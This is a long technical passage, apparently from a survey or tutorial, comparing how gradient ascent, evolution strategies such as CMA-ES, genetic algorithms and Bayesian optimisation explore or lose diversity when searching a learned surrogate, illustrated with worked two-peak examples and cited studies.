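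The latent space also limits which designs a search can find. Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato explain why in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2020). Training fits the decoder mainly in a feasible region, which contains nearly all the probability of a chosen distribution, usually a standard normal. Outside this region, the decoder often produces poor or invalid designs, such as strings that do not describe a molecule. Designs take up space within the region roughly in proportion to how common they are in the training data. If most training examples are mediocre, most of the region decodes to mediocre designs, and even a perfect optimiser may find nothing much better than the best known design. This limit also applies to evolution strategies and Bayesian optimisation.

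In high dimensions, a box is a poor match for the feasible region. Almost all points drawn from a 256-dimensional standard normal distribution lie between 14 and 18 units from the origin. Points spread evenly over the box from −4 to 4 lie about 37 units away, so almost all evenly spread starting points would fall outside the region. This may be less of a problem for Yao and colleagues. They gave a weight of only 0.0001 to the training term that pulls encoded designs towards a standard normal, so their designs may occupy a different region.

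Tripp and colleagues propose retraining the generative model with more weight on good designs. They weight each design in proportion to 1/(kN + rank), where N is the number of designs and the best one has rank 0. With the 32,898 sequences of TF Bind 8 and k = 0.001, the best sequence would count about 500 times as much as the median one. This makes more room for good designs, although a very small k would devote most of the space to a handful of them. Their full method also adds newly tested designs before each retraining, which is not possible in offline search.

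### What gradients do well

Gradients are most useful when designs have many parameters. Backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a neural network, computes the slopes for every parameter with a few times the computation of one prediction. For a robot with 688 parameters, a gradient-free method would need 689 predictions to estimate the same slopes by changing one parameter at a time.

Bohlinger and Peters compared their gradient search with gradient-free methods, including CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation, on the same frozen network and with the same penalty. They used ten random starting bodies for each of three robots. Gradient search matched the best alternative on a four-legged robot with 358 parameters and a humanoid with 514, and achieved the largest improvement of any method on a six-legged robot with 688. The strongest alternative across the experiments was the only other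 method that used gradients.

Gradient ascent is also precise once it is in a good basin. On the two-peak surrogate with η = 0.01, a run from x = 1.5 comes within 0.001 of its peak in about 40 steps. Uniform random sampling would need about 4,000 samples on average to come that close, and the gap widens quickly with more dimensions.

These advantages do not help a run that starts in the wrong basin. *SurGE* (2026) tested several optimisers on the design of a legged robot with springs, a problem with only four parameters. Adam, following the surrogate's gradient, gave the worst result and ended at a different local optimum from the other methods. Adding the same gradient to CMA-ES helped it find better designs in earlier generations. It also reduced the gap between the average and best objective values from 65.9 to 53.9, which *SurGE* interprets as the population concentrating around better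 designs. The gradient's influence had to fade during the search because a constant push interfered with how CMA-ES adapts its sampling.

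## How evolution strategies spread out and when they contract

An evolution strategy scores designs sampled around a mean, so its moves depend on the surrogate's values across a region, not just on the slope at one point. The step size σ determines which peaks influence the search. Some strategies keep σ fixed, while others, such as CMA-ES, widen and narrow the sampling region during the search.

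### Climbing a blurred copy of the surrogate

The simplest evolution strategy draws each design as m + σε, where m is the mean and ε is a list of independent standard normal numbers. It moves m to raise the average score of the cloud,

J(m) = E[f(m + σε)].

This average is the integral of f(x) times the bell-shaped density of the samples. Moving m shifts the density and leaves f alone. The derivative of the density with respect to m is the density itself times (x − m)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The slope of J is therefore

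∇J(m) = E[f(m + σε) ε]/σ.

A batch of n samples gives the estimate

g = (1/(nσ)) Σᵢ f(m + σεᵢ) εᵢ,

and the strategy moves m a short way along g. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this update to train neural networks, and describe J as a "Gaussian-blurred version" of the original objective. They draw samples in pairs, m + σε and m − σε, to reduce the noise in the estimate. They also replace the scores with ranks, so that one outlier cannot dominate a batch.

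Blurring can reverse the direction of the search. At x = 1 in the two-peak example, the surrogate's slope is −0.023, so gradient ascent moves left and ends at the true peak. If an evolution strategy starts at the same point with σ = 0.5, a pair of samples with ε = 1 and ε = −1 falls at 1.5 and 0.5, where the scores are 0.045 and 0.031. The score on the right is higher, so this pair moves the mean towards the false peak.

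The blurred surrogate has a simple formula because blurring one bell shape with another gives a third. The squared widths add up and the area stays the same, so a bump of height h and standard deviation s becomes a bump with standard deviation √(s² + σ²) and height

h · s/√(s² + σ²).

Narrow bumps lose height much faster than broad ones. The table gives results for the two-peak example, assuming that samples may fall outside the interval from −4 to 4 and that each step uses enough samples to estimate the slope well.

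| σ | Height of the false bump | Height of the true bump | Share of starts that lead to the false peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 35% |
| 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0% |

The true peak becomes the higher of the two once σ exceeds about 0.21, but this does not make a run more likely to find it. At σ = 0.5 the false peak is much lower, but blurring has also widened it and moved the dip between the peaks from 1.23 to 0.66. The strategy still climbs locally on the blurred surrogate, so more starts lead to the false peak than with plain gradient ascent.

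The false peak disappears only when σ exceeds about 1.2. At σ = 2 the only peak is at x ≈ −1.74, and every start leads there. The remnant of the false bump shifts this peak slightly to the right of the best design, but the true score there is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.7.

In higher dimensions, it takes much less blurring to change which peak is higher. If each peak has the same shape in every direction, the factor s/√(s² + σ²) applies once per dimension. In ten dimensions, the broad peak becomes the higher one at σ ≈ 0.056.

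### One mean covers one region

Samples around a single mean can spread widely without covering several modes. Suppose a run with σ = 0.5 has settled at x = −2. Two samples are on average 1.13σ, or 0.56, apart, but every sample lies on the true peak. Final selection then removes most of this spread. If the final set keeps the 128 of 640 samples with the highest predicted scores, they all lie within about 0.13 of the peak and are on average 0.08 apart.

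A much wider cloud reaches both peaks, but final selection returns only designs from the false peak, even though the mean has settled near the best real design. With σ = 2 and the mean at −1.74, about 1.2% of samples fall close enough to x = 2 to score higher than any design on the true peak. After 170 batches of 64 samples, there are about 128 of these, enough to fill the final set.

How widely a method spreads also depends on how many separate searches it runs. A batch of 64 designs can serve 64 gradient runs, each with its own starting point, or one evolution strategy with a single mean. On the two-peak surrogate, the gradient runs together reach both peaks, while the evolution strategy with σ = 0.5 settles on one. Restarting the evolution strategy from a new mean helps, but each restart uses many batches.

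Different runs of an evolution strategy can still give varied results. Salimans and colleagues used one to train neural networks to make a simulated humanoid walk, and different runs produced a wide variety of gaits, including sideways and backwards ones. They never saw these gaits with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients. This is evidence that evolution strategies explore differently, but the variety was between runs, not among the samples within a single run.

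A single cloud of samples can also have high pairwise diversity in many dimensions, because two samples in d dimensions are typically σ√(2d) apart. In the 256-dimensional latent space of the DNA task, a cloud with σ = 0.5 has an average pairwise distance of about 11, even though its mean may never leave one mode.

### Comparison with finite differences

The estimate g resembles a finite-difference estimate, which calculates a slope from the change in score after a small change in the parameters. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) argues that an evolution strategy is more than gradient ascent with a noisier gradient, because it improves the average score over a cloud of fixed width, while finite differences improve the score at one point.

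They demonstrate the difference on two-dimensional test functions:

| Test function | Wide cloud | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|
| Donut: a peak with a zero-score hole at the top | The mean settles in the hole (σ = 0.16) | Stops at the edge of the hole |
| Narrowing Path: a rising ridge that gets thinner | Stops partway (σ = 0.12) | Reaches the end |
| Fleeting Peaks: a rise interrupted by small local peaks | Passes over the local peaks (σ = 0.16) | Stops at the first local peak |
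| Gradient Gap: a slope with a flat zero-score strip across it | Crosses the strip (σ = 0.18) | Stops at the strip |

Narrower clouds behaved more like finite differences. On Fleeting Peaks, a cloud with σ = 0.048 moved from one local peak to the next but got stuck on the last, and one with σ = 0.002 never left the first. On Donut, the wide cloud's mean had the lowest possible score while the samples around it scored well.

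Finite differences with momentum also crossed the gap. To test whether momentum could substitute for the wide cloud of samples, Lehman and colleagues tried a version with no better scores on the far side. Finite differences with momentum still moved into the zero-score area, but the wide cloud stayed where it was, because it crosses a gap only if some of its samples score better on the far side.

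A wide cloud therefore suits some surrogates and not others, because it skips narrow peaks whether they are false or real. Narrowing Path shows how it can miss the best designs when these need precise settings.

The second experiment used the simulated humanoid, controlled by a network with about 167,000 weights. Lehman and colleagues took ten networks from each of three methods: an evolution strategy with σ = 0.02, TRPO, and a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks and mutates the best ones. All the networks walked about equally well. Lehman and colleagues then made 1,000 copies of each network, added random noise of size 0.02 to the copies' weights, and divided the median copy's performance by the original's. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

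The evolution strategy had trained with noise of exactly this size, which gave it an advantage. The genetic algorithm had used mutations about nine times smaller, but its networks were less robust than the evolution strategy's even when tested with noise of that smaller size. TRPO adds no noise to the weights, yet its networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, so training with noise is not the only source of robustness.

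*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2019) proves that the evolution strategies and finite-difference estimates of the gradient become equivalent as the number of dimensions grows. The finite-difference estimate divides both the change in score and the direction vector by the length of the perturbation σε. In n dimensions this length is close to σ√n, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ. For the humanoid network it would be 8.17, give or take 0.014. Because the length is nearly constant, dividing by it only rescales the estimate. Finite differences also subtract the score at the mean, but this affects the estimate less as the number of samples grows.

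The proof requires many dimensions and many samples. It also compares methods with equally large perturbations, whereas Lehman and colleagues use tiny ones for their finite differences. With large perturbations, both estimates follow the slope of the blurred function, which matches the slope at the mean only if f is nearly linear across the cloud. The proof therefore does not contradict the results on the test functions.

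Researchers still disagree about whether the blurring matters in realistic problems. Raisbeck and colleagues think an evolution strategy is unlikely to work well when σ is too large for it to approximate the ordinary gradient. The humanoid experiment is some evidence against this view, since an evolution strategy and TRPO gave different results with 167,000 weights. But the two methods differ in many ways, and a direct test would vary only σ.

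*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) shows that the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the dimension d grows, provided σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. The analysis assumes that f is smooth near the mean, that its slope there stays bounded as d grows, and that f grows no faster than a polynomial. If σ shrinks at exactly 1/√d, some effects of the function's shape across the cloud remain. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit on some cubic functions. For example, blurring x³ gives m³ + 3σ²m, where m is the mean. The slope of the blurred function is 3m² + 3σ², which exceeds the ordinary slope by 3σ², so at m = 0 the evolution strategy moves uphill although the ordinary slope is zero.

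### How CMA-ES widens and narrows its cloud

CMA-ES adjusts both the size and the shape of its cloud. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes each generation of the algorithm as a cycle:

1. Sample λ designs from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. The default λ is 4 + 3 ln n, with the second term rounded down, which gives 16 for the 56 dimensions of D'Kitty and 20 for a 256-dimensional latent space.
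2. Rank the designs by score. The algorithm ignores the scores themselves after this, so a design that wins by 0.001 counts as much as one that wins by 0.3.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better half, with the largest weight on the best design.
4. Update the covariance matrix C so that steps like the recent successful ones become more likely.
5. Raise or lower σ, depending on whether recent moves of the mean point in similar directions or cancel out.

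In its basic form, step 4 is

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ p pᵀ + c_μ Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ.

Here yᵢ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best design, divided by σ, and wᵢ is that design's weight. The vector p is a fading sum of the mean's recent moves, and the small constants c₁ and c_μ control how quickly old information fades. If good designs keep appearing along one diagonal, the cloud stretches along it. The default version also uses the worse half of the designs to shrink the cloud in the directions where they lie.

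An evolution strategy has to measure its steps from the old mean to keep its samples spread out. Hansen illustrates this on a plain slope with 150 samples, of which the best 50 survive. If the samples have variance 1 along the slope, the survivors' average squared distance is 1.47 from the old mean but only 0.28 from their own mean. Estimating the new variance from the old mean therefore widens the spread, while estimating it from the survivors' mean narrows it. If the algorithm used the survivors' mean every generation, the search would stall after moving about 2.3 times the initial standard deviation, even though the slope continues upwards.

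Step 5 uses a second fading sum, p_σ, which takes account of the cloud's shape. The rule is

σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖p_σ‖/E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)],

where c_σ and d_σ are constants and E‖N(0, I)‖ is the average length that p_σ would have if the ranking were random. On a long slope, successive moves point the same way, so p_σ becomes long and σ grows. Around a peak, good samples lie on all sides of the mean, so the moves cancel, p_σ becomes short and σ shrinks.

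One generation on the two-peak surrogate, starting from m = 0, σ = 1 and p_σ = 0, shows the first phase. If the four samples are −1.2, −0.3, 0.5 and 1.4, their scores are 0.51, 0.17, 0.03 and 0.01. The best two have weights of 0.80 and 0.20, so the mean moves to −1.02. This move is longer than is typical under random ranking, and the default constants raise σ to 1.10.

Once the mean is near −2, the cloud contracts. With these constants, σ can shrink to no less than 0.73 times its previous value in each generation, so it needs at least 15 generations to fall from 1 to 0.01. By then the samples are about 0.01 apart on average. They also have the highest scores of the run so far, so a final selection from the last batches consists of near-duplicates, as it does for gradient ascent. By default, CMA-ES keeps contracting until the cloud is about 10⁻¹² of its original size, unless another stopping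 rule applies first.

Hansen notes that step-size control prevents the population from contracting too early but not from ending up in a local optimum. The choice of initial σ can help avoid a local optimum. Hansen recommends 30% of the search range, which is 2.4 for the interval from −4 to 4. At that width, the blurred surrogate has only one peak, so early moves tend to go towards the true peak. The mean may already be in the true peak's basin by the time the cloud is narrow enough for the false peak to matter. With only four samples per generation, though, one lucky sample near x = 2 can lead the search to the false peak.

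Larger populations make such accidents less likely. Hansen reports that they improve the search for a global optimum but slow convergence, and recommends restarting with a larger population each time. One variant of CMA-ES changes the population size during the run and corrects σ each time. According to *Improving population size adapting CMA-ES algorithm on step-size blow-up* (2025), this correction can make σ grow indefinitely, so that the search never converges. Removing the correction makes the search converge too early, so the paper proposes a weaker one.

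Gradients can also shape the cloud. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2019) stretches it along the directions of recent approximate gradients. With 100 parameters, three such directions and the paper's usual setting, the cloud is about six times as wide along those directions as along the others. This reduces the noise in the estimated slope, but the search explores less in the remaining 97 directions.

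### How genetic algorithms lose diversity

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of designs, so it can hold designs from several modes at once. Mutation changes one design at random, crossover combines parts of two, and selection determines which designs survive or become parents. CoSyNE also keeps a population, but its results collapsed in the comparison by Yao and colleagues.

Selection gradually removes the lower modes. Suppose half the population is at x = 2 and half at x = −2 in the two-peak example, and each design has offspring in proportion to its predicted score. If the offspring are exact copies, the ratio of false-peak to true-peak designs grows by a factor of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 per generation. After 13 generations it is about 100 to 1, so a population of 100 would contain about one design from the true peak. If instead only the half with the higher predicted scores survives, no designs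 from the true peak remain after one generation.

Chance alone can remove a mode even when the peaks are equally high. If each new generation consists of 100 designs copied at random from the previous one, some designs are copied several times and others not at all. A standard formula from population genetics gives an average of about 140 generations before one of two modes that start out equally common dies out.

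Crossover does little to restore lost variety. Two parents from the same mode produce a child that resembles both, and identical parents produce an identical child. If every sequence in a DNA population has the letter A in the third position, crossover cannot bring back another letter there. Parents from different modes may produce a poor child. For example, averaging parents at −2 and 2 gives a child at 0, where the surrogate predicts only 0.09, so selection would probably remove the child.

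Mutation adds variety, but useful mutations are often small. The genetic algorithm in the humanoid experiment needed mutations of size 0.00224, because larger ones too rarely preserved a network's ability to walk. Only the best 5% of its 12,501 networks survived each generation. Offspring therefore stayed close to a small group of parents.

*GuacaMol* (2018), a collection of benchmarks for generating molecules, includes a genetic algorithm that represents each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. It starts with the 100 best molecules in a dataset. In each generation it draws a mating pool of 200, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the scores, and then crosses random pairs from the pool. A molecule with twice the average score appears in the pool about four times. Even if all the scores were equal, each molecule would have a 13% chance of not appearing.

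A second genetic algorithm in *GuacaMol* removes duplicates before it selects the top 300 molecules. This prevents exact copies from filling the population, but not close variants. For eight-letter DNA, 277 sequences are within two letter changes of any given design, including the design itself, so a population of 277 could have no duplicates and still consist entirely of one sequence and its variants.

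*Bayesian illumination* (Verhellen, 2025) reports that the graph-based algorithm works very well on straightforward problems but performs poorly on those with local optima and low-scoring regions, because its population's diversity collapses. In earlier work, Verhellen found that the search no longer stagnated once it kept the best molecule of each of many types in a quality-diversity archive. This supports the explanation but does not by itself prove that the loss of diversity caused the stagnation.

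In *Graph based adaptive evolutionary algorithm for continuous optimization*, Ghoumari and Nakib (2019) consider premature convergence from lost diversity the greatest weakness of evolutionary algorithms. According to the review *Computer-Aided Multi-Objective Optimization in Small Molecule Discovery* (2022), a genetic algorithm can reach only the molecules that its starting set and its mutation and crossover rules allow, so it benefits especially from measures that promote diversity.

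Collapse is not inevitable, and how varied the final population is depends on the strength of selection, the size of mutations and the number of generations. *Generative Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Scalable Batch Evaluations* (2025) reports that the graph-based algorithm finds new molecular scaffolds, the core structures of molecules, but is prone to local optima without careful measures to maintain diversity.

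### Evolution strategies with billions of parameters

Evolution strategies can also train very large neural networks, where a "design" is the full set of the network's weights. Salimans and colleagues made the method easy to run on many computers at once, and used up to 1,440 parallel workers. Each computer has the others' random seeds and can reconstruct their perturbations, so it only needs to send its score.

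Billions of weights create a different problem, because every member of the population needs its own random change to every weight. Sarkar and colleagues solve this with a method called EGGROLL. For a weight matrix W, it builds the perturbation from two thin random matrices,

E = ABᵀ/√r,

where A and B have only r columns, often just one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the number of random values falls from 16.8 million to 8,192. The network also never has to build the perturbed matrix. With r = 1, its output for an input x is Wx + σA(Bᵀx), so the whole population can share W, and each member adds a cheap correction. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in training speed for models with billions of parameters and large populations.

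Each perturbation is very restricted, but the update averages many of them, so it can change the matrix in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that if the score is locally linear, perturbations with r = 1 increase the sampling variance by only 0.098% for a matrix of this size. The average update matches the ordinary gradient exactly on quadratic functions. On other functions it can point in a different direction, and Kaya and Hashemi construct an example where it pushes the search away from a peak.

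Evolution strategies are competitive with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a standard evolution strategy reached an average accuracy of 72.07%, compared with 73.26% for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The paper's own evolution strategy, which weights problems by difficulty and repeats selected ones, reached 73.53%.

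At this scale, the population no longer has to include good candidates. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 perturbed copies per step. The model kept improving even when all 30 copies did worse than the current model. Salimans and colleagues had considered it crucial that some perturbed networks do better than the current one.

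The proposed explanation is that the perturbations are nearly equal in length, so each copy loses about the same amount of performance from being so far from the current model. The remaining differences between copies therefore reflect which directions are better. Averaging 30 copies keeps the useful part of the update and reduces the random part by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. With smaller perturbations, some copies beat the current model, but training was slower. Following only the best of the 30 directions, with the step scaled down, also worked less well than averaging.

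The same effect matters when an evolution strategy searches a surrogate with many dimensions. Suppose the broad peak of the two-peak example keeps its shape in all 256 dimensions of a latent space, and the mean is exactly at its top, with σ = 0.1. The mean scores 0.70, but the samples score only 0.20 on average, and the best of a thousand scores about 0.27. A final selection that considers only the samples would miss the search's best design, so the search should also score and save the mean.

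## How Bayesian optimisation is pushed towards untried regions

There is little left to learn about a design right beside one already tried, so Bayesian optimisation ranks it low unless its predicted score is very good. This pushes successive queries apart. The effect is strong in the two-peak example but can be weak in realistic searches, and it fades as the search goes on.

### Gaussian processes

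A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before the first query, it covers a wide range of smooth functions. Each exact score rules out the functions that do not pass through it, so the remaining ones agree near the designs already tried and differ elsewhere. At any design x, the average of their values is the predicted score μ(x), and the standard deviation σ(x) measures the uncertainty in that prediction.

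The kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the scores of two designs are related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length-scale. Two designs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and two designs three length-scales apart have a correlation of 0.01.

If the average before any queries is 0 and the scores y contain no noise, the predictions are

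μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tried design, and K holds the kernel values between the tried designs. The scores y appear only in the first formula, so with a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends on which designs have been tried, not on how they scored.

### The search loop and its acquisition function

Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes the standard loop:

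1. Score a few designs spread over the search space.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the scores so far. This includes choosing the length-scale, often as the value that makes the observed scores most probable.
3. Find the design with the highest value of the acquisition function.
4. Score that design, add it to the data and return to step 2.

The simplest acquisition function is the upper confidence bound,

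UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x),

where κ sets how much uncertainty counts. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, explain why it needs both terms. A search that follows μ alone is too greedy and tends to get stuck in shallow local optima. A search that follows σ alone learns about the whole function, including the parts where scores are low.

Expected improvement is the most widely used alternative. If b is the best score so far, it measures by how much a new design would beat b on average, counting a worse design as zero:

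EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − b)] = ΔΦ(Δ/σ) + σφ(Δ/σ), with Δ = μ(x) − b.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. (The closed form in Frazier's tutorial matches this one only when Δ is zero or negative.) Expected improvement is zero at every design already tried, because another noise-free query there cannot improve on b.

Some acquisition functions score a query by what it would reveal about other designs. The knowledge gradient measures the expected rise in the highest predicted score anywhere in the space, and entropy search measures how much a query would narrow down where the best design is. Frazier reports that the knowledge gradient has only a small advantage over expected improvement when scores contain no noise, as with a surrogate.

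### One step by hand

Suppose the Gaussian process has mean 0 and variance 1 before any queries, and the first query returns a score of 1. At a distance of d length-scales from that design, the kernel value is k = exp(−d²/2), so μ = k and σ = √(1 − k²). With κ = 2, the upper confidence bound is

k + 2√(1 − k²).

At the tried design, k = 1 and the bound is 1. Far away, k = 0 and the bound is 2. The bound peaks in between at √5 ≈ 2.24, where k = 1/√5 and the distance from the tried design is √(ln 5) ≈ 1.27 length-scales. The next query therefore goes to a design close enough to benefit from the good score but far enough away for its own score to be uncertain.

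Expected improvement gives a similar result. It is 0 at the tried design, rises to a maximum of 0.16 about 0.89 length-scales away, and falls to 0.083 far away. A variant counts only improvements larger than a margin ξ, which moves the search outwards. With ξ = 1, the maximum is about 1.3 length-scales from the tried design.

In the two-peak example, a first query at the false peak returns exactly this score of 1. If ℓ = 1 and κ = 2 throughout, the search continues as follows:

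| Query | Design x | Surrogate's score | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Starting point |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 1.27 to the left (a tie with 1.27 to the right) |
| 3 | 3.27 | 0.00 | 1.27 to the right |
| 4 | −4.00 | 0.09 | The edge furthest from all the earlier queries |
| 5 | −1.99 | 0.70 | Near the middle of the widest gap |

The fifth query lands almost exactly on top of the true peak. That precision is a coincidence, but the search was bound to sample somewhere in that gap. Gradient ascent from x = 2 would never have moved. If the search stopped here and kept the two highest-scoring designs, it would have one from each peak, and the best oracle score would be 0.70.

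### Keeping the designs in a batch apart

If Bayesian optimisation chose each of the 64 designs in a batch separately by the same acquisition function, it would choose the same design 64 times. Batch versions avoid this by giving one value to the whole batch. For designs x₁ to x_q they are

qEI = E[max(0, maxᵢ yᵢ − b)],
qUCB = E[maxᵢ (μᵢ + κ√(π/2)·|yᵢ − μᵢ|)],

where the Gaussian process generates the possible scores y₁ to y_q jointly. Wilson, Moriconi and colleagues (2017), in *The reparameterization trick for acquisition functions*, derive the second formula. The factor √(π/2) makes it equal to the ordinary upper confidence bound when the batch contains one design. In practice, programs estimate both averages from random draws.

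Only the best score in the batch counts, so a copy of a design adds nothing because it always gets the same score as the original. In the one-step example, two copies of a design 1.27 length-scales away have a qUCB of 2.24, the same as one copy. A batch with one design on each side has a qUCB of 2.96. The two designs' possible scores are slightly negatively correlated, so one is often high when the other is low.

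*Maximizing acquisition functions for Bayesian optimization* (Wilson, Hutter and Deisenroth, 2018) proves that such batch values have diminishing returns, so a design adds no more to a large batch than it would to a smaller batch contained in it. This justifies building the batch greedily, by repeatedly adding the design that most increases the batch's value. If the set of possible designs is finite and the values have a lower limit, the greedy batch achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

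The designs move apart only because the scores of nearby designs are correlated. Neither formula rewards distance or finding another mode. Beyond about three length-scales the correlation is close to zero, so moving two designs further apart adds almost nothing.

### Gradients inside Bayesian optimisation

Programs often use gradient ascent for step 3 of the loop, the search for the highest acquisition value. In 2018, Wilson and colleagues compared Adam with CMA-ES and random search for this step, giving each the same computing time. They ran Adam from 32 starting points when building batches greedily and from 64 when choosing all the designs together. On test functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, the gradient-based searches were consistently better than the others.

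A search can therefore use gradients and still spread out. In Bayesian optimisation, the gradient steps climb an acquisition function that drops around every new query, whereas plain gradient ascent climbs a fixed surrogate, so later runs can reach the same peaks again.

### A small κ or an unsuitable length-scale

In the one-step example, the bound is highest at a distance of √(ln(1 + κ²)) length-scales, where it equals √(1 + κ²).

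| κ | Distance to the next query, in length-scales | Upper confidence bound there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 2.24 |
| 6.8 | 1.96 | 6.87 |

With κ = 0, the search proposes the same design again and stalls. Wilson and colleagues (2017) used a setting equivalent to κ = 1.32 in their experiments. Theoretical values can be much larger. For a finite set of designs, Srinivas and colleagues prove their guarantee with a κ that grows slowly during the search. For the 65,536 sequences of TF Bind 8 and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, their formula gives κ ≈ 6.8 at the hundredth query.

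A long length-scale can end exploration too early, because a few scores then seem to determine the whole function. Suppose ℓ = 10 in the two-peak example and the search has queried x = 2 and x = −4. At x = −2, the Gaussian process predicts 0.41 with a standard deviation of only 0.06. With κ = 2, the bound there is 0.52, well below the score of 1 already found, so the search goes elsewhere. With ℓ = 1, the same two queries would leave a standard deviation of 0.99 at x = −2.

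### Many dimensions

A very short length-scale causes the opposite problem. Almost the whole space is then far from every tried design, so the acquisition function is nearly flat and gives the search no direction. This happens easily in many dimensions, where random points are far apart. In the 256-dimensional box that Yao and colleagues use for DNA, two random points are typically about 52 units apart, so with ℓ = 1 their correlation would be practically zero.

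*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) finds that such flatness disrupts both the fitting of the Gaussian process and the search for the highest acquisition value. On a 1,000-dimensional test function, the standard fitting method left the length-scale at its starting value of 0.69 because the gradients had vanished. If the search for the highest acquisition value starts from points where the acquisition function is flat, those points do not move, so Bayesian optimisation tests one of them and behaves like random search.

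Common software avoids the flat regions by also starting its search from altered copies of the best designs. It changes each coordinate with probability 20/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so in 256 dimensions a copy differs from its original in about 20 coordinates. Papenmeier and colleagues measured exploration by the length of the shortest path through all the designs tried. In 100 dimensions with short length-scales, Bayesian optimisation behaved like local search when it used the altered copies and like random search when it didn't. They conclude that good results in around 1,000 dimensions come from local search rather than an accurate model.

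The one-step example suggests why even a perfect search of the acquisition function would stay local. The bound is 2.24 at the best distance from the good design, 1.27 length-scales, but only 2 far away, so the next query goes near that design regardless of the size of the space. In one dimension, only two points lie at the best distance, and the search soon has to move elsewhere. In 256 dimensions, moving that distance up or down along one axis at a time gives 512 points, all at least 1.79 length-scales apart, so a search can make hundreds of well-separated queries around one design.

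In a large space, Bayesian optimisation can produce queries with high pairwise diversity without covering several modes. The queries could be nearly random, or they could spread in many directions around a single mode.

### Trust regions

Some versions of Bayesian optimisation deliberately search locally. *Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization* (Maus, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used method called TuRBO, which searches only inside a box, the trust region, centred on the best design so far. The box doubles in width after several improvements in a row, up to a limit, and halves after several failures in a row. Once it is smaller than a set minimum, that local search restarts.

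Like the cloud of CMA-ES, the box grows while the search makes progress and shrinks around a peak. After ten halvings the box is about a thousand times narrower, so all the queries inside it are very similar whatever the value of κ. TuRBO can run several trust regions at once, but it gives more queries to those with the most promising results. Maus and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation traditionally looks for a single best design, and their method adds explicit diversity constraints.

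### Convergence late in the search

The push towards untried regions also weakens as the gaps between queries fill up. At the best design so far there is no uncertainty left, so its upper confidence bound is just its score, b. Any other design has to satisfy

μ(x) + κσ(x) ≥ b

to be queried next. In the two-peak example with κ = 2 and b = 1, a region with a predicted score of 0 qualifies only while its standard deviation is at least 0.5. The top of the true peak, with a predicted score of 0.7, qualifies only while its standard deviation is at least 0.15. Once the search has learned enough about both, the only designs that still qualify are close to x = 2.

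In the theory, this concentration counts as success. Srinivas and colleagues measure regret, the difference between the highest possible score and the score of each query, and prove under certain assumptions that the average regret tends to zero. This limits how many queries can go to lower peaks. If the average regret in the two-peak example has fallen to 0.03, at most 10% of the queries can have been on the lower peak, because each of those has a regret of at least 0.3.

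Convergence can be much faster when scores contain no noise, as with a neural network that always returns the same score for the same design. de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012), in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, study a method related to the upper confidence bound. Its regret after t queries falls roughly as

exp(−ct/(ln t)^(d/4)),

where c depends on the shape of the function near its maximum. With noise, the corresponding rate is about 1/√t. The exponential result matters mainly in few dimensions. With d = 256 and t = 2,000, the divisor (ln t)^(d/4) is about 10⁵⁶, so the formula promises no noticeable progress.

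Expected improvement has a numerical problem late in the search. If the predicted score is 40 standard deviations below b, the expected improvement is smaller than 10⁻³⁴⁰, which a computer normally stores as zero. The acquisition function then looks flat even where some designs are better than others. The drug design system in *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026) therefore uses qLogEI, a version that computes the logarithm directly and replaces the sharp maximum in the formula with a smooth one. Papenmeier and colleagues found that the logarithm reduces vanishing gradients but does not eliminate them, even in a moderate number of dimensions.

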